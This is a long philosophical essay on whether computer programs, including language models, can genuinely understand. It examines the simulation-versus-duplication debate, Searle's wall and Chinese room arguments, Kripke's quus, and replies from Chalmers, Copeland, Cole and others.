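The example of currency shows that function can depend on what a system is connected to. Searle's simulated economy and a bank's computer both contain numbers that stand for sums of money, but only the bank's numbers can be used to pay people, because shops, employers and courts treat them as payments. A simulation could therefore have exactly the right organisation and still lack the function because nothing outside it responds in the right way.

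Here is how the rule applies to five processes:

| Process | What it requires | Is a computer simulation of it the real thing? |
|---|---|---|
| A storm | Moving air and water | No |
| Digestion | The chemical breakdown of food | No |
| Addition | The right sum for any two numbers | Yes |
| Chess | Moves in a game that follows the rules | Yes |
| A pacemaker's timing signal | Pulses that reach a heart at the right moments | Only when connected to a heart |

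A process can depend on particular materials without depending on a living body. A glass flask with the right acid and enzymes can break down food outside an animal. This would be more like making a synthetic diamond than simulating one, because the food is actually broken down.

The pacemaker is a mixed case. It stands in for the cells that normally set the heart's rhythm, and almost any mechanism, including a computer program, could work out the timing. But the pulses have to be real electricity and have to reach the heart. If an engineer tests the program on a simulated heart, the program may calculate exactly the same times without moving any blood.

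The rule is safest when applied to one property at a time. Russell and Norvig point out that a Hollywood storm made with sprinklers and wind machines is not a storm, but it does get the actors wet, because the water is real. Sandy, in Hofstadter's dialogue, imagines a program that simulates how a child does arithmetic, sometimes making careless mistakes, scrawling its answers or doodling on the paper. When such a program got a sum right, it would have done the sum, but we could not conclude from this that it was ever bored.

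### Is understanding more like a storm or a sum?

Where understanding belongs in the table depends on what "understanding" means. If it is a reliable ability, it belongs with chess, and a machine could have it whatever it was made of. If it is a way of organising knowledge, a simulation that reproduces that organisation understands, but one that reproduces only the answers may not. If a belief about rain has to be connected with actual rain and umbrellas, as functionalists often suppose, understanding may be more like the pacemaker's signal. Someone could also think that understanding depends on a particular material, as digestion does.

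The rule doesn't settle which of these is right, and Chandaria and colleagues reach the same conclusion about consciousness. If consciousness requires biochemistry, they say, the brain is like a hurricane, and a simulation of it leaves out what matters. If consciousness consists in processing information in a certain way, the brain is like a calculator, and a simulated mind is a real mind. Searle's storm example, they write, "simply assumes an answer". Several of the paper's fourteen authors work at Google DeepMind, and one of the fourteen is Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who has challenged the view that consciousness is a matter of computation. So one can reject the storm example without thinking that computers could be conscious.

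Their reasoning applies equally to understanding, because it concerns what a simulation keeps and leaves out, not what experiences feel like. The storm is a good illustration for someone who already believes that understanding depends on the physical workings of the brain, but it gives a doubter no reason to compare understanding to a storm rather than a calculator.

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks minds are like calculators in this respect. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* calls mentality an "organizational invariant", meaning that any system with the right pattern of causes and effects would have a mind, whatever it was made of. Hofstadter's Sandy supports a similar view by pointing out that billions of physically different brains all think. She says they share an abstract pattern, so a new medium with the same pattern would think too.

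This is weaker than it sounds, because all those brains are made of much the same living tissue. They show that thinking can survive small physical differences, but it might not survive a change to silicon. Chandaria and colleagues similarly warn that showing several different things can play the same role is not by itself evidence that any material could.

### The case for living tissue

Searle thought that anything capable of producing intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, must have causal powers equal to those of the brain. He considered understanding a biological phenomenon and expected it to depend on the chemistry of the organisms that have it, as photosynthesis and milk production do. In his view, a program captures only the "formal shadow" of what neurons do. A computer simulation of a cow's udder produces no milk, and he thought people would see that a simulated brain produces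 no understanding if they did not secretly think of the mind as separate from the body.

Searle allowed that machines with internal powers equivalent to the brain's could think, and he considered it an empirical question whether some other chemistry, in Martians for example, could produce understanding. But he denied that running a program could be enough to produce it.

Stevan Harnad, who devised the example of the Chinese dictionary, also thinks that a simulation leaves something out. In *The causal topography of cognition* (2012), he argues that computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it.

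Searle's comparison of understanding with milk is less persuasive than it may seem. Biologists know what milk consists of, so they can say exactly what a simulated udder fails to make. Nobody has yet identified anything the brain contributes to understanding, beyond its signals and how they are organised and connected to the world, that a simulation would have to leave out. Such a thing may exist, and Searle was entitled to treat it as a matter for research. But until someone finds it, the comparison mostly expresses his view that simulating understanding, like simulating milk production, doesn't produce the real thing.

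Some recent papers state the case more strongly. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that a storm is a particular physical process, with pressure gradients, convection and moving moisture. A simulation of a storm is a different physical process, voltages in silicon, that represents storms. On this view, increasing the simulation's resolution cannot make it a storm. The paper makes the same argument about consciousness, though it allows that nonliving things could be conscious if the right dynamics physically occurred in them.

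Distinguishing a simulation from the original by its physical process works well for storms but is hard to generalise. A brass adding machine and an electronic one also work by different physical processes, yet both add. Two people's brains differ in detail too when they both understand the same sentence. Any two things that do the same job differ physically in some way, so we still have to decide which differences matter.

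*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) imagines a simulation that captures everything about a storm's structure and function, but whose code never gets wet. The paper compares this with the difficulty of explaining why brain activity should come with a feeling of pain. Its argument is mainly about feeling, so it would count against machine understanding only if understanding requires experience.

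### What the word "simulation" leaves open

We have good reason not to assume that a simulation has every property of the original. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) accepts this, although it defends the possibility of conscious machines. It agrees that a film of a brain is not conscious, and that a device which copies only outward behaviour may lack the inner mechanism that matters. But it argues that calling a system a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious, because neither example rules out consciousness in an artificial system that physically has the right organisation, including the right responses when someone intervenes on its parts.

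The word "simulation" is especially unhelpful with language models, because it can mean reproducing the brain's organisation or only its outward behaviour. A program that simulated a brain neuron by neuron would copy much of that organisation, so a functionalist would have a direct reason to think that it understood whatever the brain understood. Engineers do not build language models that way, and training does not require a network to reach its answers as a brain does. Even someone who is sure that simulated understanding is real, as a simulated sum is and a simulated storm is not, still has to ask whether the network has the right organisation. When Pat asks how anyone could tell that the same kind of activity was going on inside a machine, Sandy says that the Turing test would reveal it. Chris replies that the test only looks at the outside.

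## Do symbols and computations have meaning apart from the people who use them?

Some philosophers deny that a calculator really adds or that a chess program really plays chess. They say that symbols and algorithms are human tools, and that a calculator adds only in the way an abacus does, because somebody reads its states as numbers. If they are right, everything inside a computer has only the meaning that people give it, and Feser has a reason to think that computing can produce only an imitation of understanding.

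Philosophers call a fact about a thing observer-relative if it is true only because someone treats the thing that way. A banknote is money only because people accept it as money, but its weight doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. The modest form of the claim is that what a computer's symbols *mean* is observer-relative, just as the shape "7" stands for seven only by convention, while the radical form is that even whether the machine is computing is observer-relative.

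### Searle's wall

Searle defended the radical view in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) and repeated the argument in his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He started from Turing's definition of a computer as a device that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape according to a table of instructions. A home computer has voltages instead of a tape of 0s and 1s, and engineers have decided which voltage counts as a 1. The philosopher Ned Block had pointed out that a computer doesn't need electricity either. In principle, someone could build its gates out of cats, mice and cheese, with a cat straining at its leash to pull a gate open.

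People who thought of the mind as a program were delighted by such examples, but Searle thought the examples should have worried them. A carburettor can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but it has to produce certain physical effects, which is why nobody says you could make one out of pigeons. On the textbook definition, though, something is a computer if someone can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Searle concluded that on this definition "the wall behind my back is right now implementing the Wordstar program", a word processor of the time.

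Hilary Putnam had done more than anyone to establish functionalism, but in 1988 he turned against it with a similar argument, which *From Maps to Metabolism* recounts. Suppose that WordStar passes through the states S1, S2 and S3 while the molecules in the wall pass through three different arrangements, W1, W2 and W3. An observer can then write a code that pairs W1 with S1, W2 with S2 and W3 with S3. Under this code, the wall has gone through the program's states in the right order. A longer run needs a longer code, but the observer can always write one because the molecules keep moving into new arrangements.

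Nobody could use the wall to type a letter, and Searle thought that a stricter definition of computation, requiring for example that one program state cause the next, could probably rule it out. But he didn't think this would help, because syntax would still not be a physical feature like mass. Hearts pump blood and leaves photosynthesise whatever anyone says about them, and he could find no similar fact that would make something a computer. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he described his argument that physics doesn't give symbols their form as a natural extension of the Chinese room, which was meant to show that their form doesn't give them a meaning.

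It therefore matters how one states the argument. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs it in three steps, arguing from "computers could be made of many different things" to "anything can be viewed as a computer", and then to "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If someone can explain why the wall is not a computer, the second step fails and the conclusion no longer follows. Searle's own version does not depend on the wall example, but without it, the argument needs another reason to believe that syntax depends on the observer.

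The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, takes an even stronger line. Computers "don't even compute", he writes, or do anything else, although people can use them to play, invent and solve problems. This is plausible for a pencil, which doesn't write letters, but less so for a dishwasher that washes the dishes while its owner is asleep, so Noë must have a more demanding kind of doing in mind. Siddharth Muthukrishnan, in a comment on Leiter Reports (2024), suggested that Noë thinks human thought is "entangled", meaning that what people do is inseparable from their reflection on why to do it and on what would count as doing it well. On this reading, computers neither think nor act because they don't reflect in this way.

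Muthukrishnan objected that this standard would disqualify much of what people do. A woman who ties her shoelaces while thinking about lunch is still tying them. If his reconstruction of Noë's argument is right, the argument has little to do with symbols, because someone could accept that a machine really computes and still say that it doesn't care whether it computes well.

### Plus and quus

Feser's case against computers draws on an argument that Saul Kripke published in 1982, in a book on Wittgenstein. Kripke invented a function called "quus". If two numbers are both below 57, *x* quus *y* is the ordinary sum. Otherwise, it is 5:

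- 2 quus 3 = 5, and 2 + 3 = 5.
- 56 quus 56 = 112, and 56 + 56 = 112.
- 68 quus 57 = 5, but 68 + 57 = 125.

Quus is a rule that gives the same answers as plus when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus. When she works out 68 + 57 and gets 125, a sceptic tells her that she has changed the rule, because by "plus" she had always meant quus. She cannot refute him with her past answers. If she says that she was following instructions for adding, such as counting two heaps of marbles together, he can say that she had meant something equally odd by "counting".

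If someone enters 68 and 57 into an adding machine and it shows 125, the machine isn't computing quus. But this test doesn't settle which function it is computing, because every machine has limits. When 1 is added to 999,999 on a mechanical adding machine with six wheels, the machine shows 000,000, because there is no seventh wheel to carry the 1 to. If the designer wanted a machine that adds, this answer is wrong, but if she wanted to track positions on a circular scale with a million marks, the machine has correctly computed a different function, one that starts again from zero after 999,999. The wheels are the same and move in the same way in both cases.

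Faults raise the same problem. Suppose a worn tooth makes the machine show 5 whenever someone enters 68 and 57. We say it is broken because we know someone built it to add. If its designer had built it to compute quus, 5 would be correct. Kripke argued that a machine's physical behaviour can't settle which function it computes, since what counts as a malfunction depends on what its designer intended. Feser agrees, which is why he makes an exception for the designers' intentions when he dismisses the Tinkertoy computer.

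The argument shows less than it may seem to. The wheels rule out nearly every function one could name, including multiplication and Kripke's original quus, but they do not determine what the machine "should" do outside its range or which of its results are mistakes. These gaps are real, but far smaller than those implied by the claim that a wall computes whatever one likes.

A more serious difficulty is that brains have the same limits. A brain is finite, it will never add two numbers with a trillion digits each, and its neurons sometimes misfire. Kripke's own example was a person. If finite physical behaviour cannot determine whether a machine adds, it cannot determine whether a brain does either.

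Feser accepts this. In First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, he reviewed a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who explains thought by groups of neurons that recognise patterns. One group might fire in response to the letters P, E, A and R. Feser asks whether it represents pears, the word "pear", or any set of shapes that looks like the word. He says we can't settle this by looking at what causes the neurons to fire or what they cause in turn, because any system of material processes allows more than one interpretation. But the concept of a triangle, he argues, applies only to triangles. He infers that grasping a concept is not a material process, though he thinks sensation and imagination may be.

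Many people who call computers mere tools would not want to follow him this far. If they think human beings are wholly physical, they cannot use the fact that a machine's physics allows several interpretations to argue that its symbols lack meaning of their own. They could say that human thoughts have no definite content either, which Feser considers barely coherent. Or they could say that something else about people, such as their bodies, their evolutionary history or their dealings with actual pears, settles what they mean. That seems more promising, but they have to explain why no machine could have anything comparable. Searle is in this position, because he thought brains are physical and do understand.

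It is also unclear what Feser gains by claiming that the intellect is immaterial. A person who looks inward for whatever made her mean plus finds images, words and perhaps a feeling of confidence, and Kripke argued that none of these would determine what she meant. Feser's claim rules out physical answers to the sceptic without supplying another one. He could say that concepts simply have definite content by nature. But a naturalist who said the same about some process in the brain would not have explained much, and it is hard to see why Feser would have explained more.

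### What the wall would have done

David Chalmers answered the argument about the wall in papers from 1994 and 1996. The observer's code covers only the run that happened, but a program also specifies what to do with other inputs. WordStar puts an "a" on the screen when someone presses the A key, and it would have put a "b" there if they had pressed B. Chalmers argued that a system implements a computation only if its parts would make the right transitions for those other inputs too.

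A retractable ballpoint pen meets this condition for a very simple program. The program has two states, OUT and IN, and two inputs, "press" and "wait":

| State now | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| OUT | press | IN |
| OUT | wait | OUT |
| IN | press | OUT |
| IN | wait | IN |

One can check the pen in three steps, and then try the same with a wall.

1. Pair the physical states with the program's states. The tip is either outside the barrel or inside it, and a thumb either pushes the button or doesn't.
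2. Compare an actual run. The tip starts outside, and someone presses, waits and presses again. The program goes from OUT to IN, stays at IN and returns to OUT, and so does the pen.
3. Ask what would have happened with other inputs. If she had pressed the second time instead of waiting, the program would have gone back to OUT. The pen's tip would have come back out too, because of the way the spring and the catch work.

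The wall passes the second step because its molecules go through four arrangements during the run, and an observer can pair the first and last with OUT and the middle two with IN. It fails the third step, however. The observer could count a slap on the wall as a press, but a slap at the second input would have produced a fifth arrangement that is not in her code. She could add that arrangement and pair it with OUT. But to do this for every possible sequence of inputs, she would have to work out for herself what the program would do each time and then assign her answers to the wall's arrangements.

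Chalmers also required the separate parts of a complex program to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Those physical parts must affect one another in the way the program specifies. A system is therefore extremely unlikely to implement a complex program by chance. One with only 100 two-state parts has more than 10³⁰ possible combinations of states, and it must go from each one to the correct next state.

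Gualtiero Piccinini arrives at a similar view by treating computers as a kind of mechanism. On his account, a computing mechanism handles physical states according to a rule, and two states are different if the mechanism responds to them differently. The mechanism can compute without anyone interpreting its states as standing for something.

A combination lock shows why this is a good answer to Searle. It might open when someone turns the dial to 10, 20 and 30, but not when they use the same numbers in another order. What the marks on the dial stand for is observer-relative, since the maker could have painted letters there instead. But which turns open the lock doesn't depend on an observer. That is as much a fact about the lock as pumping is a fact about the heart, even though the same pattern could exist in brass or in electronics.

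Tim Maudlin raised a problem for this condition in 1989. Suppose someone fits the pen with a hidden part that will jam it after three presses in a row. In a run with only two presses, the part never moves and everything happens as before, but the pen no longer implements the program. Maudlin asked how a part that does nothing could affect whether a machine is conscious now. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* answers that only parts that do something in the actual run should count.

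Maudlin's problem is less troubling for understanding than for consciousness. It would be strange if a pain depended on an idle part, but what someone would have done is an ordinary part of what we mean by understanding. Suppose a student recites a proof perfectly but would have been lost if the teacher had changed a single number. We would say that she didn't understand the proof, even though the teacher never changed it.

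### Lerchner's mapmaker

In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (March 2026), Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind revived the view that computation depends on an observer. The paper is mainly about consciousness, but Lerchner also rejects the idea that a neural network's model of the world could amount to genuine understanding. He states that his findings are not his employer's views, and the paper was downloaded more than 28,000 times within six weeks (PPC Land, *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious*, 2026).

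Lerchner begins with the usual picture of a computation. A machine goes from one physical state, *p*, to another, *p′*. A mapping *f* pairs *p* with an abstract state *A* and *p′* with *A′*, and the machine computes if *A′* is the state that should follow *A* under the algorithm. Lerchner asks where the mapping comes from. A transistor can settle at a stable voltage without help, but he argues that treating a whole range of voltages as the same symbol, one of a fixed set, is a further act, which he calls "alphabetization". In his view, only a being with experiences, a "mapmaker", can perform it.

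Lerchner's example is a device that steps through a series of voltages. With one key, the series represents a melody. With others, it represents the same melody backwards or a stream of stock prices. Nothing in the voltages favours any of these readings. Lerchner concludes that physical processes produce consciousness, conscious beings form concepts, and only then can they assign symbols to those concepts and compute. Functionalists think that physical processes produce computation, which then produces consciousness. Lerchner thinks this order is wrong because computation already needs a conscious being to assign the symbols.

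The melody illustrates the modest view, since the voltages are no more about music than about money. But it doesn't show that an observer decides how voltages are grouped into symbols. Suppose any voltage above 1.5 registers as high in a chip's gates. The next gate in the circuit will respond the same way to 2.0 volts and 2.1 volts. Engineers chose this design, but the gate would keep responding that way even if they all forgot about it.

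It is also unclear whether computation has to come after consciousness. People need concepts to *describe* a chip as computing, but they also need concepts to describe a storm as a storm, and there were storms long before there were people. If "computation" refers to a pattern of causes and effects, as Chalmers and Piccinini think, the pattern can exist without anyone to interpret it. It is then at least possible that computation comes first and consciousness arises from it, as functionalists propose.

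Lerchner's account of the mapmaker contains a further tension. He says the mapmaker is the whole organism, not a little person who reads the brain's symbols, and that the organism's metabolism divides up the world without the organism choosing how. So he accepts that a physical process can draw distinctions without an outside interpreter. He then has to explain why a metabolism can do this in the way that matters and a circuit cannot. He answers that experience depends on a particular physical constitution. That may be true, but it is a claim about consciousness, and he says his argument needs only a correct account of computation, not a finished theory of consciousness.

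Lerchner's claim about concepts also depends on experience. A program that sorts pictures by colour may find a cluster of red ones, but he says that this is only a dense region in its data, and that nothing has the concept of red without the experience of red. This is plausible for colours but less obvious for concepts such as "prime number" or "unpaid bill", which don't seem to come with any particular experience.

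### One gate, two readings

*From Maps to Metabolism* defends Lerchner with a better example than the wall. A logic gate of the kind Feser describes gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high. It computes AND if a high voltage means "true", but if a low voltage means "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR.

Chalmers's condition does not rule out either reading, because the gate makes the right transition for every pair of inputs under both. The paper concedes in a footnote that fewer readings remain consistent as a system becomes more complex, but argues that what the system computes always depends partly on how someone maps voltages to truth values. It adds that the same chess program could be used to play against a person or, with each square of the board assigned to a lamp, to control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation.

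A functionalist can accept that the same device can be described as computing either AND or OR, because the descriptions differ only in which state is labeled "true" and which "false." Exactly one of the four pairs of inputs gives a different output from the other three, and no observer can change which pair it is by relabeling. If understanding depends on this kind of pattern, it doesn't matter that there are two ways to label it.

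The paper also argues that Piccinini's approach still needs a mapmaker. If a brass machine and a silicon one carry out the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type that includes both, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But people also decide what counts as a pump, a category with borderline cases, and hearts move blood regardless of what they decide.

### Real structure and what it is about

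*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* answers arguments of this kind, though it does not discuss Lerchner's paper. It distinguishes three relations that are often all called "simulation". In an external simulation, an observer interprets one system's states as standing for another's. In *Heads or Tails*, Simmons (2025) gives the example of a language model asked to flip a coin, which simulates a flip only for an observer who takes the word "Heads" to represent a coin landing heads. Implementation also requires that the system would make the right transitions if it received different inputs. "Intrinsic realization" further requires that the states be the system's own, meaning that the differences between them affect how it behaves when someone interferes with it.

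The paper illustrates the last requirement with a machine that has two parts, *x* and *y*, each of which is either 0 or 1. At every step, *x* takes the previous value of *y*, and *y* becomes 1 if the previous value of *x* differs from the input, and 0 otherwise. The machine's output is *x*. Suppose that both parts and all the inputs are 0, so the output stays at 0. If an engineer directly sets *y* to 1, the output starts alternating between 1 and 0.

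A second machine could instead look up the output in a table with an entry for every possible series of inputs. No test could tell the two machines apart from their inputs and outputs. But the second machine may have no part that corresponds to *y*, and so nothing for the engineer to set. She can discover this difference with a probe, without asking anyone what either machine is for or what its symbols mean.

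This is a good reply to the radical view because it bases computation on the machine's own causes and effects, and excludes both the wall and arbitrary codes. But the paper admits an important gap. A system may have several real patterns at different scales, such as in its transistors and in the program they run, and the paper doesn't say which of them matters for consciousness. The same question would arise for understanding.

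The reply does not challenge the modest view, and it was not designed to. The paper requires a real pattern to stay the same when someone relabels its parts, which is why the gate with two readings is not a problem for it. But if a pattern stays the same under any labels, we cannot use it to work out which labels are correct. The little machine would work in exactly the same way if *y* stood for rain, a falling share price or nothing at all. A language model can therefore contain a great deal of real structure, but that alone would not show that any of it is about hamburgers.

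Feser's conclusion follows from this only if the people who assign labels to a machine are the only possible source of meaning for its states. But the machine's internal causal structure might also give them meaning, and so might its causal connections to the world. If *y* became 1 only when it rained, and the output opened an umbrella, "share price" would be a much worse reading of *y* than "rain". Feser would point out that "wet sensor" still fits. It does, but the observer can no longer choose any reading at will. Whether such connections could ever turn borrowed meaning into a machine's own is a further question.

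## Does the Chinese room prove that programs cannot understand, or only appeal to intuition?

Ten years before he compared his wall to a computer, Searle published a simpler argument. He took for granted that computers handle symbols and asked only whether handling symbols could ever amount to understanding them. If the argument works, it gives Feser the reason he needs to think that computing is the wrong type of method, however well a computer performs. Many critics think it persuades only readers who trust their first reaction to a strange scenario.

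### Inside the room

Searle thought a good way to test a theory of the mind was to imagine his own mind working as the theory says all minds work. Schank's program answered questions about stories like the one about the burned hamburger, so Searle imagined carrying out the program's steps by hand, in a language he didn't know.

He is alone in a locked room. He reads English but no Chinese, and he isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing. The second batch comes with rules in English for matching its symbols with those in the first. The third comes with more rules, which tell him what Chinese symbols to hand back. All the rules identify the symbols only by their shape.

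Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, which in Schank's program meant background knowledge about things like restaurants. They call the second batch a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The same people also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those equally well. But he understands the English stories, and he finds it "quite obvious" that he does not understand a word of the Chinese ones.

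Most critics accept that the man in the room does not understand Chinese. If someone passed him a note in Chinese warning that the building was on fire, he would look up the shapes and hand back a sensible reply, but he would not know to leave.

Searle concludes that Schank's computer doesn't understand anything by running its program, because he has the same input, output and program and understands nothing. He is arguing against a thesis he calls "strong AI", that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind". On this thesis, the computer literally understands the stories, and its program explains how people understand them. He doesn't object to "weak AI", the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He also accepts that a machine can think, since he counts brains as machines, but he denies that anything can think solely because it is running the right program.

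Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models have fatally undermined the Chinese room argument. The models' answers alone cannot have done so, because Searle assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect. But progress in AI has removed one objection to his argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the room in 2001 partly because he considered a Chinese program able to pass the Turing test so far off as to be science fiction, a view few people would express now.

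### From the room to an argument with premises

Searle later set out the argument in numbered steps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives his 1990 version, which in plainer words is this:

1. Programs are formal. They specify what to do with symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.

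So programs by themselves are neither the same thing as minds nor enough to produce them.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. The room is usually read as support for it, since the man has all the form without any of the content. If so, the argument from premises can be no stronger than the room. But Searle also said that premise 3 needs no such support. Damper's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him as saying that the argument rests on two "absolutely fundamental logical truths", that syntax is not semantics and that simulation is not duplication.

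Premise 3 looks like a logical truth when applied to the systems that logicians study. A logician who designs an artificial language first lists its symbols and the rules for combining them, and then separately specifies what the symbols stand for. The rules don't determine which interpretation she must choose. If a computer program is a set of rules of this kind, it seems to follow that no program determines what its symbols mean.

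A program that someone has written down but never run can't do anything at all, though. As Dennett noted, it can't even add. Defenders of strong AI are talking about a program that is running, which is a physical process with causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a parody by Chalmers that uses this point:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
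3. Cakes are crumbly.

So following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The premises are true, but the conclusion is false. The recipe tells a cook how to make something crumbly, though it isn't crumbly itself. Similarly, a purely formal program could specify a process that understands.

A defender of Searle can reply that a recipe calls for flour and heat, which make the cake crumbly, while a program doesn't call for any particular ingredients. Searle mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's demonstration that one could build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. This is a real difference between programs and recipes, but it only matters if understanding needs particular ingredients, as crumbliness does. If understanding depends on how a process is organised, a program might specify everything it needs. Premise 3, taken as a truth of logic, doesn't settle which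 is right, so the argument still depends on the Chinese room thought experiment.

### Could the whole system understand?

The best-known reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is the systems reply. The man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stores of Chinese symbols. According to the reply, the whole system understands the stories. The man is like the processor in a computer, and nobody claimed that the processor understood anything by itself.

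Searle thought it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some bits of paper, form something that does, but he also gave an argument. If the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head, he can work outdoors. He now contains the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

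Searle also complained that the systems reply begs the question, because its defenders simply insist that the system understands. Some of them did, but the philosopher Jack Copeland makes the point without assuming this. According to Damper, Copeland calls the man in the room Clerk and argues that if Clerk does not understand Chinese, it does not follow that the room as a whole does not. Similarly, if Clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, it does not follow that the organisation he belongs to has none there. Copeland doesn't claim that the room understands, only that Searle hasn't shown that it doesn't. Someone who is sure that no computer will ever understand anything could agree with him about that.

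Damper objects that company law creates organisations in order to own things, which makes them quite unlike the room. He adds that if the systems reply says only that the system *could* understand, it already includes Copeland's point. The second objection is fair, but it only means that the cautious version of the systems reply is the better one. The first objection misses the purpose of the example, which is to show that an inference from part to whole can fail. Searle could still say that the inference is safe for understanding, but he would need a reason specific to understanding.

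In 1948 Turing described a case closer to the Chinese room, a chess program that a person could carry out on paper. The operator need not know the rules of chess, or even that the game exists. He follows the instructions and writes down strings such as "N-KB3", which someone outside the room carries out as moves on a board. If he wins, it would be odd to say that he knows how to play chess, but almost as odd to say that no chess took place. Searle would answer that playing chess in this limited sense is not understanding it, and he may be right. But the example shows that we can't find out what the whole arrangement is doing by asking the person who carries out the steps.

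The outdoor version of the argument, in which the man has memorised the program, needs a different inference, from whole to part, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. Copeland challenges this too. He suggests that parts of our brains may solve tensor equations, a kind of advanced mathematics, when we catch a cricket ball, although most of us couldn't solve one if we tried. Searle can reply that these parts don't *understand* the equations, so the example isn't decisive. But it is hardly obvious that a person must understand whatever any part of them understands. Some philosophers, such as David Cole and Ned Block, compare the man to someone with multiple personalities.

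Cole also pointed out that Searle says little about the conversation. Schank's program could answer a few questions about what happened in a restaurant. A program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers in Chinese would not be the man's, and they might express memories he doesn't have and opinions he would reject. Cole concludes that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is a mind that the running program has created, not the man.

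This is a good reason not to treat the man's ignorance as decisive, but it depends on the "if". A character in a novel also has a height, and opinions that the author would reject, but there is nobody there to understand anything. When critics suggested that the man might contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese, Searle similarly asked what reason there was, apart from its answers, to think that the Chinese subsystem understood anything. He argued that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle".

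The question is reasonable, but Searle's description of the Chinese subsystem actually describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. He and his critics disagree about whether the subsystem knows more than the man does. Searle also objected that by his critics' standards his stomach would understand things, since we can describe digestion as processing information. They can reply that some programs produce understanding and that a stomach isn't running one of them.

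At this point neither side has shown much about the system. This is a bigger problem for Searle, because he set out to show that no program could be enough for understanding, while Copeland needed only to show that Searle had not done so.

### Adding a body, or a brain

The man who ignored the warning about the fire may have failed to understand it partly because the symbols in the room have no connection with fires, hamburgers or anything else outside it. Critics at Yale therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could see, walk and hammer nails. A child learns what hamburgers are partly by seeing and eating them, and perhaps a robot could learn in a similar way.

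Searle first notes that anyone who gives this robot reply concedes that the program alone is not enough, since they think the computer also needs a camera and legs. He is right, and the concession counts against strong AI as he defined it. But many people who wonder whether a machine could understand would allow the machine to have a camera.

Searle's main response is to imagine himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. He has more symbols to handle, but he is still only matching their shapes.

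As before, this shows that the man doesn't know what is going on. The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted that running a program isn't enough, but thought that Searle had drawn the wrong conclusion about the robot. Even if a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world, another kind might work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes an imaginary case in which the robot rampages through Tokyo while Searle, unaware of this, follows his notebooks. He wouldn't be guilty of the damage, because he didn't do it. If the robot's actions aren't his, perhaps we shouldn't assume that the robot shares his ignorance.

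The third reply came from Berkeley and MIT. Suppose the program simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading the story, instead of storing facts about restaurants. If we say the machine doesn't understand, it seems we should say the same of the Chinese speaker.

Searle found this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to propose, since the theory's attraction was that one could explain the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changed the room again so that the man operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell him which valves to open, and after he has opened them all, an answer in Chinese comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To those who think the man and the pipes together do, he replies that the man could imagine all the pipes in his head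 and still not understand it. He says that a simulation of this kind copies the pattern of neuron firings but leaves out whatever about real neurons produces understanding.

The argument has changed here. In the first room, Searle could report that he himself didn't understand. Nobody can report what it is like to be a system of pipes, so we have only the feeling that plumbing is the wrong sort of thing to understand a story. Leibniz relied on a similar feeling when he imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill.

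Neurons can seem as unlikely as programs to produce understanding. Steven Pinker mentions a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think once they discover that our heads are full of meat. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and mistakenly finds it implausible that they could understand English together, since none of them understands it alone.

Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work closely with neuroscience, thought that a single man with a rule book was too much like an old-fashioned computer that does one thing at a time. They also wanted the room to be more like a brain, so, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they imagined a great many people working in parallel, each doing a small part of the job. We would not expect any one of them to understand the conversation. Searle replied by imagining a gymnasium full of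 English speakers, and said that they obviously didn't understand Chinese either, individually or collectively.

The idea is older than the debate. In 1961 the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich published a story in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Mickevich's hero draws the same conclusion as Searle. The Churchlands would answer that no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, but the whole brain does.

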